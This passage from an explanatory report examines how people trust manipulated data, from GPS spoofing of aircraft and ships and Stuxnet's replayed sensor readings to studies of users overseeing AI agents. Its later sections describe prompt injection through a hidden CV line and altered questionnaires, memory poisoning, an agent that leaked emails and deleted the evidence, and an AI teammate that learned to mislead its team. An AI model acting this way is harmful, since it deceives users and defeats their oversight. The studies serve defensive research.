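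| ADS-B | It broadcasts the false position | Sometimes a failure warning |
| Some weather radars | They filter out ground echoes wrongly | Storm clouds missing from the display |

A false GPS signal can also prevent the navigation computer from catching the error by measuring its distance from radio stations on the ground. The computer looks up the stations' locations in a database and rejects any that seem too far away. If the false signal has moved the aircraft's apparent position by several hundred miles, the computer rejects the stations that are really nearby. Many newer aircraft also have inertial systems, but these use GPS to correct their drift, so the false signal can make them wrong too.

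Engineers designed the receiver's self-check to find one faulty satellite that disagrees with the rest. If every signal is false but they all agree, the check finds nothing wrong. Agreement among the signals is therefore poor evidence that the position is correct, as is agreement between two displays that take their position from the same receiver.

Deselecting GPS in the navigation computer neither turns off the receiver nor protects the terrain alarm, but many crews believe it does both, according to OPSGROUP. A pilot with that belief who deselects GPS and then hears "Pull up!" has a mistaken reason to think the alarm is genuine.

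False GPS signals do not affect the basic terrain alarm, which uses a radio altimeter. But both this alarm and the look-ahead alarm signal the crew to pull up, so a pilot who has learned to doubt the look-ahead alarm may come to doubt the basic one too.

### Why alarms continue after the aircraft has left

A receiver needs the satellites' positions to calculate its own. Each satellite broadcasts time-stamped data about its orbit, and the receiver stores the data until it gets a newer set. A spoofer generally sends false orbital data too, often with a time stamp several hours in the future.

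The times in this example are invented, but the sequence is the workgroup's. At noon, a spoofer sets the receiver's clock to 3 p.m. and sends false orbits for satellites 13 to 20, stamped 4 p.m. As the aircraft flies on, the false signal fades and the receiver picks up the real satellites 1 to 10, which correct its time and position. At 1.30 p.m., the real satellite 14 rises above the horizon and broadcasts its true orbit, stamped 2 p.m. The receiver's software keeps the false orbit because its later stamp makes it appear newer. The receiver then combines satellite 14's true signal with the false orbit and calculates a wrong distance. As more of satellites 13 to 20 rise and the others set, the calculated position becomes steadily less accurate.

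OPSGROUP presents this as a plausible worst case that may not follow every spoofing encounter. Its main example is a United Airlines flight from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024. The aircraft was spoofed early in the flight, and its reported position jumped around from then on. A healthy receiver would not have produced those jumps, nor would an inertial system without GPS, which would have drifted smoothly.

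Restarting a receiver may not help, because most restarts leave the stored orbits in memory. Only a full reset is certain to remove them. The terrain system can also retain false data, and the workgroup found that it may not work properly even after GPS reception returns. Some crews heard false alarms from cruising altitude to landing and could not silence them.

IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, draws on about 370,000 flights. In a significant number of cases, receivers took more than 30 minutes to recover from interference. An airliner cruising at 450 knots covers 225 nautical miles in 30 minutes, so its receiver can still be out of action when the aircraft is far beyond the transmitter. A receiver that seems to have recovered may also malfunction again during the approach, when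 the crew no longer expects trouble.

### The 2024 survey of flight crews

The workgroup's survey drew 1,997 responses, 96 percent of them from pilots. About 70 percent of respondents rated their concern about spoofing's effect on flight safety as very high or extreme, and 91 percent rated it moderate or higher. About 77 percent reported at least a moderate effect on workload.

The respondents were unusual in that about three-quarters had experienced spoofing themselves, and OPSGROUP warns readers not to take that as the share of all crews who have. People who are worried about something are also more likely to fill in a survey about it. If very concerned pilots were three times as likely to respond as the others, a figure of 70 percent among respondents would correspond to about 44 percent among all pilots, which is still a large share.

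Concern about safety also differs from distrust of an instrument. A pilot can be very worried about spoofing because they still obey the terrain alarm and expect a false one to make them climb into other traffic. The workgroup concluded that trust in the alarm has already eroded, but it based this on crew reports and its members' judgment, without trust ratings from before the spoofing began.

### How false alarms become normal

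Crews told the workgroup that false terrain alarms had become so common that they now treated warnings with suspicion and reacted late. Airlines were also accepting more risk in small steps that each seemed minor, which the workgroup calls the *normalisation* of risk. It also describes "spoofing fatigue", quoting one comment from crews: "so we stop reporting, and become used to it".

If crews stop reporting, the number of reports can fall while the number of attacks rises. The data then underrepresent the people who have adapted most.

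The simulator study of airline pilots showed that a few false alarms can lead pilots to silence a terrain alarm. In the crew reports, this response continues beyond one flight and becomes routine. Ignoring the alarm in cruise can be rational, as it was for Carey over Pakistan. But the workgroup worries that pilots may also ignore it on an approach among hills, or ignore the basic alarm, which spoofing cannot affect.

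The evidence for this carry-over is incomplete. Crews reported missing other, valid warnings because spoofing had filled their displays with messages. The workgroup lists ignoring genuine terrain alarms as a risk, but gives no case of a crew doing so after spoofing.

Other crews reacted too strongly. In some reports, a crew climbed in response to a false alarm at cruising altitude, where an aircraft has little spare power to do so, and the speed fell rapidly towards a stall. Several crews making visual approaches nearly landed on the wrong one of two parallel runways because the map had shifted. Looking out of the window was a poor check because the map had already led the pilots to expect the wrong runway.

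Between January and July 2024, controllers at one air traffic control centre filed 2,021 reports of GPS interference and classed 595 of them (29%) as spoofing.

| Consequence reported by the control centre | Reports |
|---|---|
| Aircraft needed radar guidance because they could not navigate by themselves | 382 |
| Terrain alarm sounded | 36 |
| Problems with the collision avoidance system | 14 |
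| Aircraft climbed without clearance | 8 |

Crews obeyed 8 of the 36 recorded terrain alarms, or about one in five, but the true share was probably lower. A controller can see an unexpected climb on radar, but learns of an alarm that the crew ignored only if the crew mentions it. The records therefore probably leave out some ignored alarms.

Air traffic controllers regularly saw aircraft leave airports affected by spoofing on the wrong track, sometimes towards restricted areas, and the crews often did not know until a controller told them. This is among the best evidence that operators overlook real manipulation. It exists only because ground radar provides an independent check, so it leaves out false positions that caused no visible turn.

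### Counting attacks from 2024 to 2026

Spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in the first half of 2024 and about 1,500 a day by the summer. OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing* (2024), a summary of its workgroup's findings, gives the increase as 500 percent, but a rise from 300 to 1,500 is 400 percent. The workgroup also counted 41,000 spoofed flights between 15 July and 15 August, which is closer to 1,300 a day.

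IATA (2026) reported 193 percent more spoofing incidents in 2025 than in 2023, and 67 percent more jamming incidents. These counts depend on airlines' willingness to file reports. IATA's separate flight-data programme records when aircraft lose GPS, whether or not anyone reports it. The rate rose from 39.9 losses per 1,000 flights in 2023 to 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025, an increase of 43 percent over two years. The recorded losses suggest that the growth in jamming is real but may have levelled off. They are a poor measure of spoofing, because a spoofed receiver may keep reporting a position.

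In late April 2026 the CNN journalist Katie Hunt reported in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* that GPS interference was affecting around 900 flights a day. The figure came from Benoit Figuet, whose company also supplied the workgroup's regional counts. It is lower than the 1,500 spoofed flights a day in 2024, but that does not necessarily mean the problem has eased, because the 2024 figure is a summer peak for spoofing and the 2026 one is a general figure for interference. Finland's transport agency received 421 reports in January and February 2026, or about seven a day, up from fewer than five a day in 2025.

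EASA and EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, assume in their *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) that interference will persist for the foreseeable future, and they aim to contain the threat for at least three years. The effects listed in the plan include climbs that crews have not coordinated with controllers. The plan also describes a future standard that would require receivers to recover once they leave an affected area. At its 2025 assembly, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, updated and reissued its resolution on interference. EASA (2026) revised its safety bulletin in July, adding standard wording for pilots and controllers.

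Franklin (2026), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, a briefing for EASA's air operations community, writes that many crews face interference in their operations and may not know at first whether the problem is in their own aircraft or affects everyone nearby. Pilots in the experiments had the same difficulty, and it evidently persists after years of spoofing.

Ron Hay, president of the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations, which represents more than 160,000 pilots, told CNN that the true danger was that false warnings were becoming normal. He feared that pilots would lose trust in critical safety systems, though he said passengers need not worry about safety. He had not experienced spoofing himself and was relaying what colleagues had told him. The FAA likewise warns in its 2026 guide, quoted by Hunt, that pilots and organisations may develop a higher tolerance for risk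 and that lost trust can be hard to regain.

Kuosmanen, the Finnair instructor, said that pilots are used to interference and can manage it, but he did not want it to become a new normal. Such familiarity can reflect skill or complacency, and it is hard to tell which from a crew's calm. Researchers would need to see how crews used to interference respond to a genuine alarm.

### What accidents can reveal

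Accident records so far show no clear sign that spoofing has made crews much less safe, although a large effect should eventually appear there. IATA counted eight fatal accidents among 38.7 million flights in 2025. Its measure of fatality risk has been zero since 2019 for airlines registered in the Middle East and North Africa, many of which fly regularly through affected areas.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because fatal accidents are so rare. At 1,500 a day, about 550,000 flights would be spoofed each year. From 2021 to 2025, there was an average of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, so we would expect about 0.1 a year among the spoofed flights. If spoofing made these flights ten times as dangerous, we would still expect only about one a year, and more than a third of years would have none. Accident statistics can therefore rule out a catastrophe on most spoofed flights,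 but not a large increase in risk.

Individual accidents are hard to interpret for other reasons. On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines crew lost GPS near Grozny, Russia. According to Hunt, the preliminary report from Kazakhstan includes voice logs in which the pilots reported "pull up" warnings. They abandoned the landing in fog after two attempts. On the way back to Baku, the aircraft lost its main controls, and it crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 of the 67 people aboard. Russia's president later said that Russian air-defence missiles had exploded near the aircraft.

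Figuet said that interference was not the primary cause but had prevented the landing. Ramsey Faragher of the Royal Institute of Navigation, a British learned society, thought the aircraft would very probably have landed an hour earlier with working satellite navigation. Faragher's judgment is reasonable, though fog also contributed. It does not show that distrusting or obeying an alarm led to the deaths.

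AIN's *NTSB Preliminary Report Notes GPS Jamming in King Air Crash* (2026) reports that an air ambulance struck terrain during a visual approach to Ruidoso, New Mexico, on 14 May 2026, killing all four people aboard. The crew had reported losing GPS, and controllers had asked the military to stop jamming. According to ABC News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026), pilots had been warned of the jamming in advance. The preliminary findings do not establish whether the loss of GPS contributed to the crash. If it did, the accident would show that operators can be in danger even when they know data are missing, which is a different problem from believing false data.

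### Ships and the position on the chart

Accounts from ships more often describe where the receivers placed them than what the officers thought. One exception comes from the master of a tanker near Novorossiysk, on the Black Sea, who reported a problem to the US Coast Guard in June 2017. His GPS placed the ship at an inland airport while showing an accuracy of better than 100 metres. He had the bridge equipment tested, found nothing wrong, and asked the crews of other ships, more than 20 of which had the same problem.

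The master first looked for a fault in his own equipment, as most pilots in the experiments did. He could rule that out because other ships had the same problem, and independent receivers rarely develop the same fault at once. The other ships were little help in establishing his true position, because the same false signal had affected their receivers. The error was also too large to miss. A master whose displayed position was wrong by a few hundred metres might have sailed on and reported nothing.

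Researchers from the University of Texas demonstrated a less obvious attack on a yacht in the Mediterranean in 2013. They gradually shifted the position its GPS reported, and the crew corrected what looked like a drift off course. Each correction took the yacht off its planned course, while the electronic chart showed it still on that course. The test shows how well a gradual attack can work on the equipment, but the captain had agreed to it, so it gives little idea of how soon an unsuspecting crew would grow suspicious.

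In June 2025, during fighting between Israel and Iran, interference disrupted the reported positions of nearly 1,000 ships a day in and around the Gulf, and naval advisers warned ships about it. Two tankers, *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn*, collided near the Strait of Hormuz on 17 June. The United Arab Emirates' energy ministry initially attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgment aboard one of the ships. An officer might make such a misjudgment with or without a false position, so the collision's timing and place are weak evidence of spoofing.

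The best record of what a bridge team believed while following a wrong position comes from the 1995 grounding of the *Royal Majesty* near Nantucket, which involved no attacker. The US National Transportation Safety Board interviewed the ship's officers. The cable to the GPS antenna had come loose soon after the ship left Bermuda. The receiver then estimated the position from speed and heading, without allowing for wind and current, and indicated the change only in small letters. After more than 30 hours the ship was about 17 miles off course.

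The officers had checked the position every hour, but they compared the GPS reading with a map display that took its position from the same receiver, so the two always agreed. A separate radio navigation receiver on the bridge would have revealed the error. The chief officer saw a radar echo roughly where he expected a buoy and took it to be that buoy, but it was a different one. The second officer did not see the next buoy but told the captain he had.

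Because the officers trusted the position, they took an echo in approximately the right place as confirmation and did not treat a missing buoy as evidence against it. A spoofed position could have the same effect, since their reasoning did not depend on why the reading was wrong. An attack might produce clearer warning signs than a loose cable, or it might produce fewer.

### Normal readings at Natanz

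In most reports from aircraft and ships, the false data eventually contradicted something the operator could see. The attackers at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant tried to prevent that. Their malicious software, Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, hijacked the controllers that ran the plant's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. It also fed manipulated inputs to the control room.

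Researchers recovered the code, so they could work out what it was built to do. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, found that one version closed valves to raise the pressure in the centrifuges. It first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop to the control room during the attack. This would deceive both the staff and any automatic alarms that used the same data.

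A recording is more convincing than a frozen number because real readings fluctuate. The loop would repeat about 171 times an hour, and an operator might in principle have noticed this, but only by studying the small movements of a gauge that seemed to be working perfectly. Comparing gauges would not have helped, because their values were recorded at the same time and were consistent with one another.

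Another version changed the centrifuges' speed. According to Symantec's analysis, it would raise the motors' drive frequency from 1,064 to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes, wait about 27 days, cut it to 2 hertz for 50 minutes, and wait again. Operators in the control room would continue to see normal values. On that schedule, the speed display would be false for 65 minutes in about 54 days, or less than 0.1 percent of the time. An operator whose trust matched the display's average accuracy would have trusted it almost completely during the attack.

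International inspection records show that Iran removed about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. Stuxnet probably destroyed many of them. The exact number is uncertain because this type of centrifuge often broke down without sabotage, which also gave the plant's engineers an innocent explanation for the losses.

Accounts of what the operators thought are much less certain. In 2012 David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported, from interviews with unnamed officials, that the attackers wanted the Iranians to blame themselves and that the plant had dismissed staff. He also reported a story circulating at the International Atomic Energy Agency that the Iranians had come to distrust their instruments so much that they posted people in the plant to radio back what they saw. The officials had reason to present the operation as a success, and the story about the observers was second-hand.

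The code supports the narrower conclusion that the attackers meant the displays to give operators no cue to distrust them. It cannot establish that operators did trust them, because operators could still notice broken centrifuges, whatever the recorded readings showed. If the story about the observers is true, the staff had realized they needed an independent check. They may still have suspected faulty instruments rather than an attack, since posting someone beside the machines would have been sensible in either case.

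## People relying on AI systems that have been fed tampered data

Unlike the operators at Natanz, who saw gauge readings and had to interpret them, people who use an AI system often see only its conclusion, such as a diagnosis, a ranking of job candidates or a finished email. If an attacker has altered the scan or document behind that conclusion, the user may never look at the altered part. The earliest experiments involved doctors, who still examined the images themselves.

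### Tampered medical scans

Mirsky and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, used an image-generating program to add or remove lung tumours in CT scans. With a hospital's permission, they showed that an intruder could intercept scans as they left the scanner. Three radiologists with two to seven years' experience diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that the researchers had altered 60 of them.

The radiologists found cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added tumours. They missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans where the program had removed the tumours. On the untouched scans they were right in 59 of 60 readings. They thought about a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. Only one radiologist mentioned anything odd, which was some noise where a tumour had been.

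An AI screening program that read the same scans reported cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours and in only four of the 30 with tumours removed. It would have agreed with nearly every false diagnosis made by a radiologist who used it as a second opinion. The radiologist and the program depended on the same altered data, like two cockpit displays that share a GPS receiver.

The radiologists then read 20 more scans, this time knowing about the attack. By the paper's figures, added tumours fooled them 70 percent of the time, down from 99.2 percent, and removals 90 percent of the time, down from 95.8 percent. A suspicious reader can examine an added tumour, but a removal leaves only normal-looking tissue. The 70 percent figure is based on just seven added tumours in five scans, so the benefit of the warning is very uncertain. The warned radiologists also suspected tampering in some genuine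 scans.

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, ran a similar test with mammograms. Their alterations made a diagnostic AI program misclassify 69.1 percent of the cases it had originally classified correctly. Five breast-imaging radiologists looked at 436 images, half of them altered, and judged whether each was real, without having to make a diagnosis. They recognised between 29 and 71 percent of the fakes, and those with more experience had no clear advantage.

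The researchers then showed the radiologists 100 real images beside their altered versions, and tested them again on new images. One radiologist clearly improved, recognising 51 percent of the fakes instead of 35 percent while still accepting 97 percent of the real images. Another recognised 65 percent of the fakes, up from 51 percent, but she also rejected 51 percent of the real images, up from 35 percent. She had become more suspicious but no better at telling real from fake, as her *d′*, the measure used earlier for alarms, fell from 0.41 to 0.36. The least experienced radiologist recognised fewer fakes than before.

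Zhou and colleagues consider some extra false alarms tolerable because rechecking an image may be a small burden. Whether the false alarms are tolerable depends on how rare tampering is. Before the training, the best reader recognised 71 percent of the fakes and wrongly rejected 6 percent of the real images. At those rates, if an attacker altered one mammogram in 1,000, she would query about 84 genuine images for every fake she caught.

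### Wrong advice that people can and cannot recognise

Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, studied how people's trust changes when an attacker makes an AI adviser give wrong answers. Trust and reliance fell most when the errors came on tasks where people were confident of their own judgment, probably because people recognise bad advice most easily when they already know the answer. The researchers also wrote a program that estimates a person's trust to decide when to attack, and attacks timed this way did more damage than those on simpler schedules.

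Such an attack is meant to make people stop using an adviser that is normally helpful. *Position* (2025), a paper on human factors in attacks on AI, likewise argues that errors caused by an attack also make the system look unreliable and may lead users to disengage.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested an attack that leaves an AI's wrong answer unchanged but makes the accompanying explanation more persuasive. The more than 200 participants trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations almost as much as right answers with ordinary ones. The most effective explanations resembled an expert's, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics. People were most vulnerable on hard tasks and in factual fields such as medicine. Those who were younger, had less formal education or already trusted AI highly were also more vulnerable.

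Together, the two experiments suggest that errors on easy questions make people less willing to use an AI adviser, while errors on hard questions are more likely to go unnoticed. Because people lose trust over the errors they notice, a fall in trust is a poor measure of how much false advice they have accepted.

In Lee's simulated plant, one fault lowered trust for several trials. Fan and colleagues found that trust carried over little from one task to the next, perhaps because each answer came with its own explanation and most participants based their trust on that. Someone who has caught one false answer may therefore still believe the next. Repeatedly detecting attacks did gradually lower trust, and a run of sound answers restored it.

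The attacker may also exploit changes in trust within a group. In *Learning to Lie*, an AI assistant on a trivia team learned a model of its three human teammates' trust and used it to lead the team to worse decisions.

### Agents compromised through what they read, remember or do

Bad advice usually does no harm until someone acts on it, but an AI agent may already have acted by the time the user sees the result. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether users notice when an attacker has compromised their agent. Each of the 303 participants did three of nine tasks, which took about 40 minutes in total. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

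In five tasks, the researchers used prompt injection, tampering with what the agent read. For example, hidden text in a CV led the agent to favour the wrong job candidate, and an altered questionnaire led it to report a patient's depression as far more severe than it was. Three attacks affected the agent's memory, and one of them caused it to include health details from a medical appointment in a flight booking. The ninth affected how the agent used a tool, making it overstate one taxi company's fare so that the user would choose another.

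Afterwards, participants answered whether they had noticed "anything unusual or questionable" in the agent's output. Those who answered "yes" or "unsure" counted as having perceived an attack. To count as having identified it, they also had to describe correctly how the manipulation worked. For example, a user who noticed a strange spelling in a cover letter had perceived an attack, but to identify it they had to realise that something in the job advertisement had caused the spelling.

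Among participants who saw only a general notice about risks at the start, 8.6 percent sensed something odd. Fewer than a third of those, or 2.7 percent of the group, could correctly explain it.

The higher figure may overstate how many attacks people detected because it includes everyone who was unsure. All nine tasks also contained an attack, so there is no record of how often people would find something odd in the work of an agent that had not been attacked. The lower figure may understate how many people were alert enough to protect themselves, because a user can reject a poor cover letter without knowing what made it poor. Neither figure measures override, since a participant could notice a problem and still accept the agent's work.

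Some attacks also left little evidence for users to notice. In the email task, the agent sent private information to the attacker and then deleted both the attacker's message and its own reply. A user who carefully read every remaining email could have found nothing wrong. The low perception rate therefore reflects both how closely people looked and how well the attacks hid their effects.

Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It counts 85 of the 303 participants (28 percent) as having perceived an attack, a higher share than it reports for any of the three kinds of warning, so the rates for each warning are probably shares of tasks rather than of people. The paper also gives two different sets of sizes for the groups that received each kind of warning, so its finer comparisons are less reliable than its main finding that most attacks went unnoticed.

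### Experts and sceptics

Before the tasks, 97 percent of participants at least moderately trusted AI systems to do tasks accurately. About three-quarters said they often or always checked the output, and about as many were confident they could identify problems. Neither their confidence nor their stated habit of checking predicted whether they perceived an attack.

Technical expertise didn't help either. The table shows the share who perceived an attack under three kinds of warning.

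| | Notice at the start | Reminder beside every answer | Alert that interrupts the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT and coding professionals | 6.8% | 18.4% | 22.2% |
| Other users | 9.6% | 21.5% | 26.5% |
| Everyone | 8.6% | 20.0% | 25.0% |

Li and colleagues call this an "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that professionals concentrate on the quality of the agent's work and assume the process behind it is sound. This is plausible, but the evidence that experts do worse is weak. With groups of this size, chance would produce a gap like the one in the first column at least one time in four. Professionals also did different tasks from many of the other participants, because the researchers reserved the programming and medical tasks for people with relevant backgrounds. The safer conclusion is that being good with computers gave no visible protection.

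The results for scepticism are mixed. Participants who perceived an attack had started with somewhat lower trust in AI, averaging 3.68 out of 5 compared with 3.96 for the rest. But the share who perceived an attack was almost the same among people with low initial trust (8.2 percent) and high initial trust (8.3 percent).

Knowing of past AI failures was a more consistent predictor of whether participants perceived an attack. Of those who did, 81 percent had previously experienced or heard of problems with AI systems, compared with 65 percent of those who did not.

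Detection varied more with trust in the particular piece of work. People who put little trust in the agent's output noticed 23 percent of attacks, while those who trusted it more noticed 7 percent. But they rated their trust after finishing the task, so noticing something odd may have lowered their trust, rather than low trust helping them notice.

Participants rated the attack on the medical task as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, yet its perception rate was only 7.3 percent. Li and colleagues interpret this as a gap between knowing that a task is risky and acting accordingly. But their published sample questionnaire asks for the severity rating only after revealing the manipulation, so the ratings don't measure whether participants recognised the risk while working.

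### Warnings that reassure

Only 24 percent of the people who received the general notice at the start remembered seeing it. One said they had missed any risk alerts because they were "more focused on solving problems". The reminder and the interrupting alert worked better, but even with the alert, people perceived only a quarter of the attacks.

The alert had a larger effect on understanding. With it, the identification rate was 17.2 percent, so about two-thirds of the participants who perceived an attack could explain it, compared with less than a third with only the initial notice. Part of this improvement may have come from the alert appearing when the agent's output was suspicious, which showed people where to look. The experiment included no false alerts, but a detector in practice would produce some, and these can lead people into errors, as the false warning to the pilots over Munich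 did.

Many participants who missed the attack said afterwards that they trusted AI more than before. Large increases were more common among those who had seen the reminder or the alert. One participant said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". People seem to have taken the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them. But they had received a warning during an actual attack and had not acted on it, so they had less reason to feel safe than people whose alarm stays silent because nothing is wrong.

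The interrupting alert helped much more on some tasks than on others. Compared with the initial notice, it raised the perception rate from 6.3 to 40 percent for cover letters and from 9.8 to 50 percent for web searches. For travel the rate rose only from 7.9 to 15 percent, and for email from 9.3 to 15 percent.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how much effort checking takes. A user can read a letter quickly, but verifying fares or tracing what happened to an email takes longer. This explanation fits the results, though the researchers did not vary the effort within a task. The figures with the alert seem to come from about 20 people per task, so 40 percent would be eight people and 15 percent would be three.

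### Overseeing an agent on manipulative web pages

Some web pages use *dark patterns*, which are designs that steer people or AI agents towards choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share their data. A dark pattern closely resembles a manipulated input, except that the misleading material comes from the page's owner rather than an intruder.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared people working alone with people overseeing an agent. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks, such as buying a product, and watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, doing another eight. They could let a recording continue, which counted as approval, or skip it, which counted as disagreement. Each task contained one of 16 dark patterns, and nobody told the participants that the study was about these.

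On average across the 16 patterns, people avoided the manipulation 72 percent of the time when they worked alone and 85 percent when they oversaw Operator. The paper reports that people were less likely to fall for the pattern in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised the agent, but four of those 14 were ties, so results improved for ten patterns and worsened for two.

Much of the improvement probably came from the agent, Operator. In an earlier part of the study, it avoided 11 of the patterns without help and stopped to ask the user about the other five. If it behaved the same way in the recordings, the overseer only had to leave it alone in 11 tasks, and the other five depended more on the overseer's decision.

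| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful option selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Across these five rows, avoidance of the manipulated choice rose from 33 to 54 percent. Stopping to ask seems to have helped, but people still approved that choice nearly half the time. Each row's percentages come from only about 11 people, so the individual rows are uncertain.

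The scoring also favoured caution. Participants often ended a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and the researchers counted these stops as avoiding the manipulation. Every page contained a dark pattern, so a participant who stopped the agent every time would have scored perfectly without completing a purchase.

Oversight narrowed people's attention. Participants said they had not noticed a manipulation in 66 percent of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59 percent of those they did themselves. Several had looked only at the product that Operator chose, and one said, "I did not even see other ones."

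Watching the agent also took effort. Operator showed its plan in one panel and its actions in another. Eight participants described switching back and forth, and they often missed an action because the screen changed so fast. Thirteen had to guess why the agent made a choice. The study did not measure workload with a scale such as the NASA-TLX, so the size of this burden is unknown.

Agents that write software also stop to ask, usually for permission to run a command or change a file. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about these requests. Practitioners understood an agent mainly through what they could see and review, and were less sure what it did out of view. How closely they scrutinised requests depended on their trust, the time they had and the importance of the task.

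Asking for permission does not ensure that people will refuse harmful actions. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. They explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done.

### Missed errors without an attacker

Users also miss errors that nobody planted. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company supervised Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a browser. On the hardest task, comparing aquarium ticket prices, 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer.

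In another task, the user believed the agent's log, which said it had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart contained only two. Looking at the cart would have been an independent check, whereas the log came from the same agent that had made the mistake. If an attacker has compromised the agent, users have even less reason to trust its account of what it did.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied such oversight in more detail. In their experiment, 36 people used an agent to write short Python programs. Some programs were correct, some failed a set of automatic checks, and some had a silent defect, meaning they were wrong but passed the checks. Participants knew from the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee a correct program.

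Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. For 34 of the 43 they failed to fix, they had rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Visible failures were much easier to identify.

The misses did not come from a simple failure to check. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the automatic checks. In 40 cases they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of these cases and fixed it in 26. (They fixed two more in other ways.)

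One program, for example, added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work would not necessarily reveal this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should be zero. Participants had to think of that test, run it and realise what the result meant.

In the Python study, beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Li and colleagues found no such advantage for IT professionals. This may be because reading the code could expose every defect in the Python study, whereas some of the attacks in Li and colleagues' study left no trace in the work that users saw.

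A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the actual decline may be much less steep.

### How much of the failure is due to the attack

Participants in the Python study failed to fix 61 percent of the silent defects, while users in the study by Li and colleagues missed about 91 percent of the attacks when they had only the initial notice. This 30-point difference does not measure the effect of having an attacker, because the tasks also differed. The Python participants had requirements to test against, could run the program as often as they liked, and had to fix a defect rather than just notice it.

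If an attack and an ordinary mistake produce exactly the same output, the user has no reason to respond to them differently. Most of the failure can therefore happen without an attacker. People accept work that looks complete and plausible when nothing signals a problem, which fits the earlier findings on automation bias.

An attacker can still do more harm by choosing errors that are hard to catch. In the Python study, the share of silent defects that people fixed averaged 39 percent, ranging from 75 percent for the easiest program to 8 percent for the hardest. An ordinary agent makes some mistakes that are easy to catch and some that are hard. An attacker who could always cause the hardest kind would reduce users' success to 8 percent, even if users checked just as carefully.

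Attackers can also hide the evidence, as in the email task, or aim for harm that does not affect the requested work. A user who asks for a summary and receives an accurate one has little reason to suspect that the agent also sent the document to someone else. Checking the summary would not reveal this, so the user would need a separate record of the agent's actions and a reason to look at it.

To separate these effects, researchers would have to give people the same tasks with untouched agents, agents that make ordinary mistakes and agents under attack, and record what people accept or reject in each case. None of these studies did so, so their results are more informative about how often people miss bad work than about how often they reject good work, or how either rate changes when they suspect an attacker.

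The choice of agents also limits these studies. GPT-4o and the 2025 version of Operator are old by late-2026 standards, and the Python study used a controlled agent with defects the researchers had planted. Li and colleagues tried their attacks on five other models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and three versions of Gemini), and the attacks succeeded more than 93 percent of the time on each. Newer agents may resist more of these attacks, or stop to ask the user more often.

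Agents that better resist manipulated inputs could make users less watchful, since people monitor automation less closely when it seldom fails. But users already notice so few attacks that this would do little harm. Suppose 100 attacks all succeed against an older agent and its users notice 9, leaving 91 unnoticed. If a newer agent blocks 90 of the 100 and its users notice none of the rest, only 10 succeed unnoticed.

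## Procedures, training and display design

Users of a compromised AI agent often had no sign that anything was wrong, but pilots in a spoofed area can face an alarm that keeps sounding when they are in no danger. In the 2024 briefing for the FAA, Clausnitzer describes the resulting dilemma. Pilots learn to trust their instruments and follow standard procedures. When false terrain alarms repeat, they must either go against their training by ignoring a warning or fly an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre. They cannot mute the spoken warning or turn it down, and may be unable to identify or disconnect the false signal. In a later version of the slide, the FAA (2024) warns that the extra workload and desensitisation can contribute to or directly cause an accident.

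An unnecessary climb can itself be dangerous. In June 2024 an aircraft cruising at 37,000 feet climbed without clearance after a terrain alarm, while another approached from the opposite direction at 38,000 feet. According to CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), the first aircraft reached 37,400 feet before it descended, so the usual vertical gap of 1,000 feet could have shrunk to 600. Controllers noticed the climb and told the crew about the other aircraft. Terrain alarms take precedence over collision alerts in the cockpit, so a false "pull up!" can suppress a warning that the climb is bringing the aircraft too close to another.

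Nyikos and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to cockpit notifications. Most show only whether a system is working or inoperative, and very few show that it is working on bad data. Pilot training is also based on the assumption that the indications are correct.

### A decision about each source

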